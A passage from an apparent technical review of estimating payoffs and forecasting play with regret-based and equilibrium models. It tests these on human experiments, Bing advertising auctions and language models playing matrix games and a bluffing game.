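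The paper tests the method on a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, using nine accounts in one industry that changed their bids often. Some changed them several times an hour, which suggests that software was doing the bidding. For each listing (an advert and the keyword it bids on), the method finds the value that minimises regret as a fraction of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value. About 30% of a typical account's listings had almost no regret or negative regret, which is possible because changing bids over time can beat any fixed bid. The rest were spread fairly evenly up to a regret of 40%, and the paper concludes that the bidding on many of these was still in a learning phase.

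High regret may reflect unfinished learning, but it may also reflect a persistent habit or a goal that the model leaves out. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) measured regret in an auction experiment in which they assigned the bidders' values at random. In the second half of the session, the people with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. The low-value bidders kept bidding too much, perhaps because they were frustrated at losing. Since the values were assigned at random, the difference can't be due to the kind of person who received a low value.

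### From a set to a single estimate

The Bing study's choice of the value with the smallest regret is called the minimum-regret estimate. To see how it works in Game 1, suppose again that an observer doesn't know Row's payoff x for Up-Left. Row's average payoff was 8.29 + 0.07x, because Up-Left occurred in 7% of rounds and the other three outcomes contributed 8.29. Always playing Down would have earned 9.32, and always playing Up would have earned 0.68x. So

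regret(x) = max(9.32, 0.68x) − (8.29 + 0.07x).

The regret is lowest where the two fixed actions earn the same, at x = 13.7. This is also the Nash estimate, which assumes the same indifference. Nisan and Noti note that the two methods agree in all 2×2 games like these. They considered only whole numbers, which gives a minimum-regret estimate of 13, compared with the true payoff of 10.

The regret curve contains more information than its lowest point. Regret is lowest at x = 13.7, and it rises by 0.61 for each point x increases above that but by only 0.07 for each point x falls below it. If the true payoff were 16, Row would have lost a lot by mostly playing Down, but if it were 10, Row would have lost little. An observer who believes that people more often make mistakes that lose them little than mistakes that lose them a lot should therefore guess that x is below 13.

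Nisan and Noti's quantal regret method does this by averaging over all the candidate payoffs:

estimate = Σₓ x·e^(−η·regret(x)) / Σₓ e^(−η·regret(x)).

The regret weight η, which the paper calls λ, sets how fast a candidate loses credit as its regret rises. With η = 3, some of the weights are:

| Candidate x | Row's regret | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
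| 13 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 0.01 |

The candidates below 13 have modest weights, but there are many of them, and they pull the average down to 10.2. This is very close to the truth, though partly by luck. The estimate would be 8.9 with η = 1 and 12.3 with η = 10. As η grows, the estimate approaches the minimum-regret estimate, and as η falls to zero, it approaches the middle of the range the observer allowed.

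The method does worse than Nash at estimating Column's payoff from Up-Left, which is actually 8. Regret is lowest near the Nash estimate of 9.9, but here the regret curve is flatter to the right of that point, so the average moves up, further from the true payoff. I get an estimate of 11.4 with candidates from 0 to 22, and 14.3 with candidates from 0 to 100. The QRE method overestimated the same payoff, also because Row seldom plays Up.

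The method has a Bayesian justification. If each candidate is equally likely at the start, and the probability of a whole sequence of actions is proportional to e^(−η·regret), then the formula gives the posterior mean of x, which minimises the expected squared error. This requires the normalising constant to be the same for every candidate. Nisan and Noti admit that this model isn't realistic, and justify it only by a lack of further knowledge.

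The suggested value of η in the quantal regret method is one over the smallest payoff difference that players would care about, which is taken to be about 3% of a typical payoff. η has the same units as λ in a QRE (one over payoff), but λ determines how likely an agent is to choose each action, while η determines how much an observer should believe each hypothesis about the agent's payoffs. The method therefore gives no probability for the agent's next move. To get one, a forecaster has to combine the estimated payoff with a separate model of how the agent acts.

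### How accurate are the estimates?

Nisan and Noti tested the methods on data from two sets of human subjects. The first set of data came from all 108 sessions of Selten and Chmura's twelve games. Nisan and Noti hid each of the eight payoffs in turn and estimated it from the other seven and the observed frequencies.

The second was their own auction experiment, with 24 groups of five people. Each group competed for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and each person had a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Half the groups used the generalised second-price rule. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best, so the equilibrium estimate of that value is the average bid. The table gives root-mean-square errors. The second-price auction has two equilibrium figures because economists have proposed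 two ways of applying equilibrium to it.

| | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 games (points) | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions (coins) | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Second-price auctions (coins) | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Quantal regret did best in every row. It was the most accurate in eleven of the twelve 2×2 games, and all three methods did very well in the other. Its error of 2.29 is also lower than the 2.82 that Noti later found for QRE on the same sessions. In the 2×2 games, minimum regret beat equilibrium only because estimates were restricted to whole numbers, and rounding usually moved them in the right direction.

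In the second-price auctions, both equilibrium methods estimated bidders' values less accurately than a constant guess that ignored the bids. Guessing 30.5 coins for everyone, the middle of the range from 1 to 60 that Nisan and Noti searched, would have given an error of 8.85, lower than that of either method. Minimum regret was only slightly better than this guess, and the version based on relative regret, which the Bing study used, was worse, with an error of 11.06. This is a reason to be cautious about the Bing study's finding that advertisers bid 60% of their value. In their 2018 paper, Nisan and Noti also found that minimum regret put the value of the lowest-value bidders in second-price auctions at 137% of the truth on average. If values were similarly overestimated on Bing, the advertisers shaded their bids less than the estimates imply.

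Using knowledge of a game's rules can matter as much as the choice of method. Six of the twelve games are constant-sum, and an observer who knows this can combine the evidence from both players, since one player's payoff determines the other's. Minimum regret then has an error of 1.66 and quantal regret 1.94, which reverses their ranking. Estimating payoffs from one person's record instead of a group's average, as a trader studying a single rival would have to, raises the errors for all twelve games to 4.72 for equilibrium, 3.40 for minimum regret and 2.95 for quantal regret.

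Every subject in these experiments was human, and the scores measure how well the methods recovered payoffs, not how well they predicted moves. The auction results show how different these tasks are. The bidders never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids increasingly often during the session, yet quantal regret estimated about 82% of their values to within 6 coins. Later researchers have used regret to forecast bids, but that requires further assumptions about how bidders behave.

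### Payoffs from the play of algorithms

When several payoffs are unknown at once, the assumption of low regret can be satisfied trivially, because an agent whose payoffs are all zero has no regret whatever it does. More generally, halving every payoff halves the regret. In an auction, the payments are in money, which fixes the scale of the payoffs. In the tests on Game 1, the seven known payoffs fixed it. Otherwise, the observer has to impose a scale.

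Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, estimate players' payoffs with a method closely related to minimum regret. For each observed situation, they add up the most that each player could have gained by changing its action alone, then choose the payoffs that minimize the average total. In simulations with 20 firms selling in seven markets, the method's predictions for new market conditions stayed accurate as noise was added to the observed actions. An older method, which fits the equilibrium conditions directly, failed once the noise passed about 5%. They warn that a model can predict the equilibria perfectly with the wrong payoffs, since different payoffs may lead to the same equilibria.

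One response is to report every payoff that fits the observed play. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) do this for exact or approximate Nash play in two-player games in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, and derive the best possible rate at which the error can shrink as data accumulate. Another response is to intervene by paying the agents. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), an observer can pay no-regret learners according to what they do and learn their payoffs from how they respond. A marketplace operator might be able to do this, but a competitor probably couldn't.

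Lomys and Magnolfi designed their method specifically for AI agents. It keeps every set of payoffs for which the observed frequencies are within a certain distance of a coarse correlated equilibrium. That distance depends on how quickly no-regret algorithms are guaranteed to learn. They applied the method to prices on Swappa, a marketplace for used phones, and estimated that the largest sellers' average markups were between $21 and $51 per phone. They had to assume that these sellers used no-regret pricing, and the estimates can't be checked against the sellers' true costs, which are unknown.

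The method could be checked only in simulations, in which two pricing algorithms had costs with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. After 500,000 rounds, it could rule out only standard deviations above 9.30. After 4 million rounds, it put the mean between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61. Much of this imprecision comes from the worst-case guarantees, because the algorithms' actual regrets were about a tenth of the worst-case average. With the actual regrets, 100,000 rounds were enough to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation closely. An outside observer can't calculate those regrets without already knowing the costs, so they would have to estimate the regrets from simulations of similar algorithms.

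## How is a set of low-regret outcomes narrowed to one forecast?

When every agent has low regret, average play must lie in a set of equilibria, but a forecaster needs a single distribution. The set can be wide, as in the modified rock-paper-scissors game from Hartline's review, where both players lose 6 points if they tie. The game's only Nash equilibrium gives each of the nine combinations of moves a probability of 1/9. The best-responding players described earlier never tie, and play each of the other six combinations a sixth of the time. Both distributions, and any mixture of them, are correlated equilibria. A forecaster who knows only that neither player has swap regret can't tell whether to expect ties in a third of the rounds or in none.

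Knowing that the agents are no-regret learners doesn't narrow the set to one forecast either. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) proves that in a market with two sellers, every correlated equilibrium is the long-run average of play between some pair of no-regret learners. In the proof, the sellers follow a fixed schedule of prices whose frequencies approach the chosen equilibrium. If one seller departs from the schedule, the other switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm, so its average regret goes to zero whatever the first seller does.

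In some games, it hardly matters which low-regret outcome the forecaster chooses. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (2017) shows that in congestion games, such as traffic on a road network, the coarse correlated equilibria all get closer to a single traffic pattern as each participant's share of the traffic shrinks. In other games, the forecaster needs a rule for choosing among the outcomes.

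### Choosing the most even distribution

The usual rule is to choose the maximum-entropy distribution, the one closest to uniform, from those that meet the constraints. The entropy of a distribution ρ over joint actions a is −Σ ρ(a) ln ρ(a), which is highest when every joint action is equally likely. The constraints that define a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, and entropy is strictly concave, so exactly one correlated equilibrium has the highest entropy. *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) proposed this rule for selecting among a game's many equilibria.

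The main argument for the rule is that the maximum-entropy member has the best worst-case log score of any forecast when the true distribution could be any member of the set. In the rock-paper-scissors game, this member is the uniform Nash equilibrium, which scores −ln 9 = −2.197 per round whatever the players do. A forecast that rules out ties scores −1.792 per round if the players never tie, but minus infinity if they tie even once. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, use the same argument for games that move between states as the players act.

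This is a reason for caution in a forecaster who knows nothing else, but not a reason to expect agents to play this way. The maximum-entropy forecast has the best-responding players above tying in a third of all rounds, but they never tie. In preliminary experiments, Ortiz and colleagues found that the play of no-regret learners did not seem to settle on any particular correlated equilibrium, let alone the one with the highest entropy.

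### Forecasting without knowing the payoffs

To compute a correlated equilibrium, the forecaster must know everyone's payoffs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, found a way around this. They assume that a player's payoff is a weighted sum of features that the forecaster can measure, with unknown weights w. For a driver choosing a route, the features might be travel time, distance, fuel, and time spent waiting in traffic. The forecast must then have no more regret than the observed play under every possible w:

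regret(forecast, w) ≤ regret(observed play, w) for all w.

If the drivers prefer low regret, they have no reason to prefer their actual behaviour to the forecast, whatever their true weights are.

This amounts to infinitely many conditions, but they reduce to a finite list. Take a deviation f, such as "driver 3 takes the highway whenever it would have taken the bridge". Let r_f(σ) be the list of average changes in driver 3's features that f would cause if everyone otherwise played according to σ. The driver's gain from f is w · r_f(σ), and regret is the largest such gain over all deviations and drivers. The inequality holds for every w exactly when each list for the forecast σ̂ is a weighted average of the lists for the observed play σ̃:

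r_f(σ̂) = Σ_g c_fg r_g(σ̃), with every c_fg ≥ 0 and Σ_g c_fg = 1.

This follows from treating each list as a point in space. If a point from the forecast lay outside the region that the observed points enclose, then for some w the deviation it represents would gain more than any deviation from the observed play. Waugh and colleagues call the distributions that satisfy these constraints inverse correlated equilibria.

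The constraints are linear in σ̂ and c, so maximising entropy subject to them is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The solution has the form

σ̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ_f θ_f · r_f(a)),

where r_f(a) lists the changes that f would cause in outcome a. Outcomes that would leave players with a lot of regret under the fitted weights θ_f are therefore unlikely. Averaging the θ_f gives an estimate of w, but Waugh and colleagues tested only the forecasts, not whether this estimate was close to the true weights.

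The researchers first tested the method on seven simulated drivers with four routes each, which makes 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers' true behaviour was a correlated equilibrium the researchers had computed. After only 16 observations, the method predicted almost as well as it ever would. A simple count of joint outcomes needed about 10,000 observations to predict better. The method needs little data because it uses the observations only to estimate the average effects of deviations, and the seven drivers have just 84 possible swaps of one route for another between them.

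The fitted model also worked on altered versions of the game, where counting past outcomes doesn't help. The table shows the log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The logistic model uses the same features but does not use regret. A uniform forecast would have a loss of about 6.8, and a perfect one about 2.7.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Inverse correlated equilibrium |
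|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018), in a longer version of *Computational Rationalization*, tested the method on real decisions held out of the fitting. In one data set, groups of four students repeatedly chose whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. With expected payoff as the only feature, the method beat both the count and logistic regression at every sample size. Adding features that summarised the history of play, such as recent action frequencies and rewards, substantially improved both feature-based methods and narrowed the gap between them. With these features, logistic regression predicted better when there was little data. Recent history could apparently predict much of what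 had looked like strategic reasoning.

The other data set covers six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties. In each quarter a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing, and in over 80% of cases no chain did anything. Logistic regression improved on the count by 2.6%, a method that treats each chain as a lone decision-maker improved on it by 4.3%, and the regret-based method improved on it by 6.3%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, and the regret-based method did better only at predicting which one would.

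### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

If the payoffs are known, the forecaster can compare observed play directly with the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. Real agents usually violate these conditions a little, so Zhao and colleagues relax them. Suppose each player learns its own action from a joint distribution ρ. Player i's average gain from playing b whenever it was due to play a_i is

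G_i(a_i → b) = Σ ρ(a_i, a₋ᵢ) [u_i(b, a₋ᵢ) − u_i(a_i, a₋ᵢ)],

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and the sum runs over all of them. In a correlated equilibrium no such gain is positive. In a correlated quantal response equilibrium (CQRE), each gain may be as large as a slack γ, which is zero or more and can differ for each action of each player. Of all the distributions within these limits, the CQRE is the one with the highest entropy.

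A CQRE exists for any choice of slacks because every Nash equilibrium satisfies the limits. It is unique for the same reason as before. With all slacks at zero, it is the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium. When each slack is at least the most a player could gain by abandoning the corresponding action, the limits exclude nothing and the forecast is uniform.

Game 1 has four possible switches. The table gives the average gain from each in the session discussed earlier and the slacks that best fit that session. UL stands for the probability of Up-Left, and so on.

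| Switch | Average gain | Observed | Best-fitting slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to Down | 10·UR − UL | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Down to Up | DL − 10·DR | −2.19 | no effect |
| Left to Right | 10·UL − DL | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Right to Left | DR − 10·UR | −0.12 | 0 |

The four gains always sum to zero when the first and fourth are multiplied by ten. So if none of the gains is positive, all of them are zero, which happens only at the Nash equilibrium. Without slack, the model therefore makes the same poor forecast for Column as the Nash equilibrium does. The two positive gains in the session are the players' regrets from the previous sections.

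Whenever every outcome has a positive probability, the CQRE has the form

ρ(a) ∝ exp( Σ_i Σ_b μ_i(a_i → b) [u_i(a_i, a₋ᵢ) − u_i(b, a₋ᵢ)] ).

An outcome is therefore more likely the more each player would lose by switching actions in it. Each switch has its own multiplier μ, which is zero unless the limit on that switch is binding. The formula resembles the logit rule, but its multipliers follow from the slacks and aren't fitted separately. It also uses the payoff differences in the particular outcome, whereas the logit rule uses each action's expected payoff against independent opponents. In the session, the multipliers are 0.75 for Up to Down, 0.27 for Left to Right, 0.48 for Right to Left and zero for Down to Up.

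Fitting the model requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. Zhao and colleagues first rescale the payoffs so that the largest possible gain from a switch is 1. For each candidate set of slacks, the inner step finds the maximum-entropy distribution. The outer step searches for the slacks that minimise the KL divergence of that distribution from the observed play. For a 2×2 game, the search starts with 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations of slacks and then refines the best ones. The inner problem is convex, but the outer one can have several local minima, so the search may miss the best fit.

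The result is a distribution over joint actions. To forecast one agent, add up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which it takes a given action. The fitted CQRE for the session gives Up-Left 0.070 and Up-Right 0.029, so the forecast for Up is 0.099. A forecaster who knows what the other player is doing can condition on it:

P(Up | Left) = 0.070 / 0.680 = 0.103 and P(Up | Right) = 0.029 / 0.320 = 0.091.

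Column's owner could use these numbers, since it knows its own move before it sees Row's. They barely differ here, but conditioning on one's own move can improve a forecast a lot. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where the agents never tie, each plays paper a third of the time, but an agent about to play paper can be sure that its opponent won't. This holds only while whatever links their moves stays in place.

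### Results on people and language models

Zhao and colleagues fitted CQRE and logit QRE to Selten and Chmura's twelve games. For the AI data, they used six OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the smaller "mini" version of each. They showed each model the payoff table and asked for the label of one action, without an explanation. They paired the models in every combination, with 200 pairs of choices per combination in each game. They also constructed human–AI pairs by multiplying a model's action frequencies by those of the human subjects, without having any person play against a model.

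| Who played | Distributions fitted | Mean KL, CQRE | Mean KL, logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI against AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human–AI, constructed | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

On human play, CQRE's mean KL divergence is 57% lower than logit QRE's, and CQRE fits better in nine of the twelve games. On AI play, its mean divergence is only 3% lower, and this advantage comes entirely from Games 1 and 7. Over the other ten games, logit QRE's mean divergence is lower by 0.006. Logit QRE also fits the constructed human–AI pairs better.

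Both models fit the AI agents' play badly. Even Nash equilibrium, with a mean KL divergence of 0.085 on the human data, fits people much better than either model fits the agents. Sampling noise can't explain the poor fit, since with 200 pairs of choices it would add less than 0.01 to the divergence.

All of these scores measure fit to the observed play, so they favour the model with more parameters. Logit QRE has one parameter per game here, while CQRE has four, which is more than the three numbers needed to specify any distribution over four outcomes. A version of CQRE with a single slack, and so only one parameter per game, has a mean KL divergence of 0.0072 on human play, which reduces the lead over logit QRE from 57% to 23%. It fits better in six games, worse in five and equally well in one.

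Even with four slacks, the model can't fit every set of frequencies, because a slack can't be negative. In the session from Game 1, an exact fit would require a slack of −0.12 for the switch from Right to Left. If negative slacks were allowed, the model could match any frequencies in these twelve games, provided every outcome occurred. CQRE would then have the same problem Haile and colleagues identified in unrestricted QRE.

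CQRE also has the same difficulty as logit QRE with Games 1 and 7. Any given slacks lead to the same forecast in both games, although people played them differently. CQRE fits both games closely only because Zhao and colleagues chose new slacks for each. A forecaster who used the slacks from one game to predict the other would miss the difference in play.

Logit QRE is also not a special case of CQRE, despite CQRE's name. In Game 3, logit QRE has a KL divergence of 0.0002 on human play, and CQRE has 0.0261. CQRE could not fit worse if it included every logit QRE and the search had found its best fit. *Quantal Correlated Equilibrium in Normal Form Games* (Černý, An and Zhang, 2022) defines a different combination of quantal response and correlated equilibrium that does include every QRE. In this version, each player receives a private signal and then makes a noisy choice in response to it.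 A forecaster who uses it has to know or estimate how the signals are generated.

### Was there any correlation to model?

Forecasting a joint distribution is useful because the agents' choices may be linked, but almost nothing could have linked them in Zhao and colleagues' AI data. Each model received a single request with no history, no public signal and no information about which model it was playing. Some pairs were assembled afterwards from decisions the models had made separately. The only thing two players in a match might have shared was the shuffled order of the action labels, and the paper doesn't measure whether this mattered.

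The constant-rate baseline multiplies each player's own choice frequencies together, so it would fit far better than either equilibrium model if the players' choices were independent. With 200 independent pairs, its KL divergence from the observed joint play would average about 1/(2 × 200) = 0.0025, compared with 0.235 for CQRE. The baseline fits the constructed human–AI pairs perfectly because Zhao and colleagues made those pairs by multiplying frequencies.

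The session from Game 1 shows the same thing in human play:

| | Observed | Logit QRE | CQRE | Constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Left | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| Up-Right | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Down-Left | 0.610 | 0.585 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Down-Right | 0.280 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.285 |
| KL divergence | | 0.044 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |

CQRE fits this session much better than logit QRE because its extra slacks let it reproduce each player's own frequencies more closely. Correlation contributes little to the advantage, since the constant rates include no correlation and fit even better.

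Correlation is more plausible when the same agents meet repeatedly. Waugh and colleagues point out that players who can't communicate may still play in correlated ways, because each is learning from the same history. CQRE might therefore suit logs from a real market better than it suits these one-shot choices, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it on repeated play between language models.

### Larger games

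Zhao and colleagues also had the six models play seven two-player games with three, five or seven actions each. CQRE fitted better in 111 of 147 comparisons and logit QRE in 24. The other 12 were too close to rank. The reported KL divergence, averaged over the seven games, is 1.09 for CQRE and 3.43 for logit QRE.

Most of that gap must come from faulty logit QRE fits in two of the games. The reported average KL divergence for logit QRE is 10.6 in a game with three actions per player and 7.4 in one with five. A uniform forecast has a KL divergence of at most ln 9 = 2.20 with nine outcomes and ln 25 = 3.22 with 25. Logit QRE is uniform when λ is zero, so a correct search for the best λ could not have done worse than that. In the other five games, the averages are 1.14 for CQRE and 1.20 for logit QRE. CQRE still wins 75 of the 105 comparisons in those games, but by much smaller margins.

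CQRE did better than logit QRE for all 56 combinations of models in a game with three players and three actions each. Its mean KL divergence was 0.495, compared with 0.632 for logit QRE. Each model saw only its own payoffs, so it could not have worked out an equilibrium.

CQRE described the GPT-5 models less well than the older ones. When the GPT-5 models played each other or themselves, they concentrated on fewer outcomes, and CQRE's KL divergence was 1.7 to 3.3 times as high as for the other pairs in the same game. In the three-action game, they chose the Nash equilibrium 98–99% of the time, while CQRE spread probability over several outcomes. Spreading probability too widely is a natural weakness of maximum-entropy selection, and it will matter more if newer agents also tend to settle on a single action.

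## Do fitted equilibria predict a language model's next move in competitive games?

Zhao and colleagues measured only fit to observed play, and few researchers have tested equilibrium models of AI agents on moves not used to fit them. In the most direct test, a bluffing game, how often each language model had bluffed predicted its later decisions at least as well as any equilibrium did.

### The benchmark from human play

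The evidence about people is much better. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten data sets containing 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They repeatedly fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored its predictions on the remaining tenth.

The main alternatives to QRE were models of limited reasoning depth. In a level-k model, a level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In Game 1, Row plays Down at levels 1 and 2, while Column plays Right at level 1 and Left at level 2. Players' beliefs about each other can be wrong in these models, unlike in an equilibrium.

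QRE and the limited-depth models each did better on about half of the data sets, and the limited-depth models did better on the pooled data. The best of the established models, quantal level-k, combines limited depth with QRE's payoff-sensitive mistakes. Nash equilibrium did worse than all of these on most data sets. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add random errors before they could score its predictions.

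### Fits to 22 language models

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, fitted a similar hybrid to 22 language models in 13 small games, with 30 independent trials per model and game. They call it truncated QRE, although it isn't an equilibrium. Each player draws a reasoning level from a Poisson distribution with mean τ, believes the others reason at lower levels, and responds by the logit rule with precision γ times its own level. The fitted τ and γ are the values that make the observed choices most likely.

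Jia and colleagues treat τ as a measure of strategic reasoning, and by this measure OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. But they scored the fits on the same 30 trials used for fitting and compared them only with uniform random choice. So we can't tell from these results whether truncated QRE would predict a new move better than a count of past moves.

The fitted numbers may also fail to carry over to another game. In three versions of one competitive game, with baseline, high and low stakes, the estimated depth of IBM's Granite-3.1-8B was 1.43, 0.003 and 3.43. Many of the depth estimates may also be meaningless. When γ is zero, the fitted model predicts uniform play whatever the depth τ is, so the choices contain no information about depth. Jia and colleagues list γ for 16 of the language models in 13 games, and 79 of these 208 estimates are zero to three decimal places.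 DeepSeek-V2.5 has a γ of zero in 12 of the 13 games, yet its reported depths there range from 0.17 to 1.41.

A good fit can still misdescribe how the language model chose. In the baseline competitive game, o1 had the greatest fitted depth, 4.74 steps. But in its reasoning, it consistently looked for the action with the best worst case, which requires no forecast of the opponent. That rule may be more useful for predicting o1 than the fitted depth.

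### A bluffing game and its equilibrium

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) held out data in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which corrects an earlier version of their study. They withdrew several of that version's main results after checking the raw transcripts. Seven language models played 400 ten-round bluffing games against each other and copies of themselves.

In each round, both players receive a private value from 1 to 6, with every value equally likely. Each claims a number, which may be the true value or anything higher. At the same time, each sets a threshold and challenges the opponent if the opponent's claim reaches it. A threshold of 7 means never challenging. The points add up as follows:

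| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Claims compared | 3 for the higher claim, or 1 each for a tie |
| A player challenges a bluff | 4 to the challenger, −4 to the bluffer |
| A player challenges an honest claim | −2 to the challenger, 2 to the honest player |

Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved one round of this game exactly. In the equilibrium they found, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and everyone else is honest. Players set thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 with probability 3/16 each, and a threshold of 7 with probability 7/16.

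To check this, consider a claim of 6. A player makes this claim honestly with probability 1/6 and as a bluff while holding a 1 with probability 1/12, so a third of such claims are bluffs. Challenging one earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, so players are indifferent between challenging and not challenging. The same is true of claims of 3, 4 and 5.

In this equilibrium, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do. Players therefore bluff in 2/3 of the rounds in which they have one of these three values.

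These choices have little effect on payoffs, though. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, a bluff to 3 or higher earns 0.25 points on average, and an honest claim of 1 or 2 earns nothing. A player with a 3 earns 0.25 points either way. As with the Column players in Game 1, the payoffs are so close that we have little reason to expect the equilibrium frequencies.

### The held-out test

The task was to predict whether a player bluffed in each round where it had a value of 3 or less. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted each forecast to 70% of the games and scored it on the other 30%, keeping all the rounds of a game together. They repeated this for five random splits. Two of the seven models gave too few genuine replies to use. The table shows the average held-out log-likelihoods for the other five, and their overall bluff rates.

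| Model | Bluff rate | Constant rate | QRE | Equilibrium rate of 2/3 | Equilibrium by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.732 | −0.620 | −0.693 | −0.615 | −7.191 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.630 | −0.650 | −0.691 | −0.644 | −6.410 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.109 | −0.363 | −0.693 | −1.020 | −10.032 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.291 | −0.605 | −0.693 | −0.899 | −7.645 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.711 | −0.608 | −0.680 | −0.611 | −6.156 |

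The constant-rate baseline beat QRE for all five models. QRE did little or no better than a coin flip, because the best-fitting λ was close to zero for almost every model.

The equilibrium's overall bluffing rate of 2/3 predicted play about as well as the baseline for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and nearly as well for Gemini 2.5, even though nothing in the forecast was fitted to the data. But these three models happened to bluff between 63% and 73% of the time, close to 2/3. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0, which bluffed much less, the same forecast was worse than a coin flip.

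The last column uses the full equilibrium, in which a player always bluffs with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3. The models' decisions agreed with it only 29% to 56% of the time. The size of the negative scores is partly an artefact of the test, which replaced probabilities of zero with one in a million and so penalised each wrong forecast by 13.8. But a forecast that is wrong about half the time isn't useful for a yes-or-no decision.

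A model's private value did help to predict its bluffs, but not in the way the equilibrium implies. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. Using a separate count for each value instead of a single count would improve the average score across all its rounds from −0.58 to about −0.51. An opponent couldn't use this directly, because it doesn't see the private value when it chooses a threshold. The whole test is done from the position of a researcher who knows the private values.

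None of these constant forecasts used the order of moves either. Among genuine replies from all the models, the bluff rate rose from 57% in the first two rounds to 64% in the next two, then fell to about 50% by the end. A forecast that followed these changes might have beaten the baseline.

### What the QRE forecast assumed

The poor QRE scores are less damaging to QRE than they look, because the fitted model did not use the game's real payoffs. It kept an index from the first version of the study. If r is the assumed chance of a challenge, the index values a bluff of c at

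(1 − r)(c + 2) − 4r,

and an honest claim of v at v + 0.6r. With a value of 1 and r = 0.4, a bluff of 6 is worth 3.2 and honesty is worth 1.24. In the real game, the claimed number is never paid out, and against an equilibrium opponent the two choices earn 0.25 and 0.

The index also relied on a fixed rule for beliefs. It assumed that every model began with r = 0.4 and that after each round r moved 40% of the way towards 0.6 if the opponent's threshold had been 5 or lower, and towards 0.2 otherwise. Nobody fitted these numbers to the models' behaviour. They matter a lot, because at r = 0.6 being honest about a 1 becomes worth more than bluffing a 6.

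The choice of actions may also have hurt QRE. The test treated bluffing and honesty as two actions, so a λ of zero gave each a probability of 0.5. But a player with a 1 has five ways to bluff and one way to be honest. If each legal claim is an action, a player who chooses uniformly bluffs with probability 5/6, 4/5 or 3/4, depending on the value. By my calculation, this forecast, which needs no fitting, would score about −0.63 on all of Claude Haiku's rounds, noticeably better than a coin flip. Listing two wordings of an acceptance as separate actions creates the same problem.

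The test therefore shows that this particular index fails, but it doesn't show how a properly specified QRE would do. For Claude Haiku, we can use the real payoffs to work out part of what such a model would predict. The opponent can't see the player's true value, so the payoff from a given bluff doesn't depend on it. A higher value leaves fewer possible bluffs. It also makes honesty at least as profitable as it is at a lower value, because a higher honest claim wins more comparisons and attracts more mistaken challenges. A logit QRE with any λ must therefore predict less bluffing as the value rises from 1 to 3, whatever the opponents do, but Claude Haiku bluffed more. A corrected QRE could still match its average bluffing rate, but not this increase.

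A precise estimate of λ does not prevent such errors. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted the same index to the models' exact claims, they got a λ of 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini (95% interval 0.93 to 1.31) and 0.53 for Claude Haiku (0.47 to 0.58). In their simulations, the method recovered λ well when the data came from the fitted model. More games would have narrowed the intervals but would not have made the index more realistic.

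### Moves that no model chose

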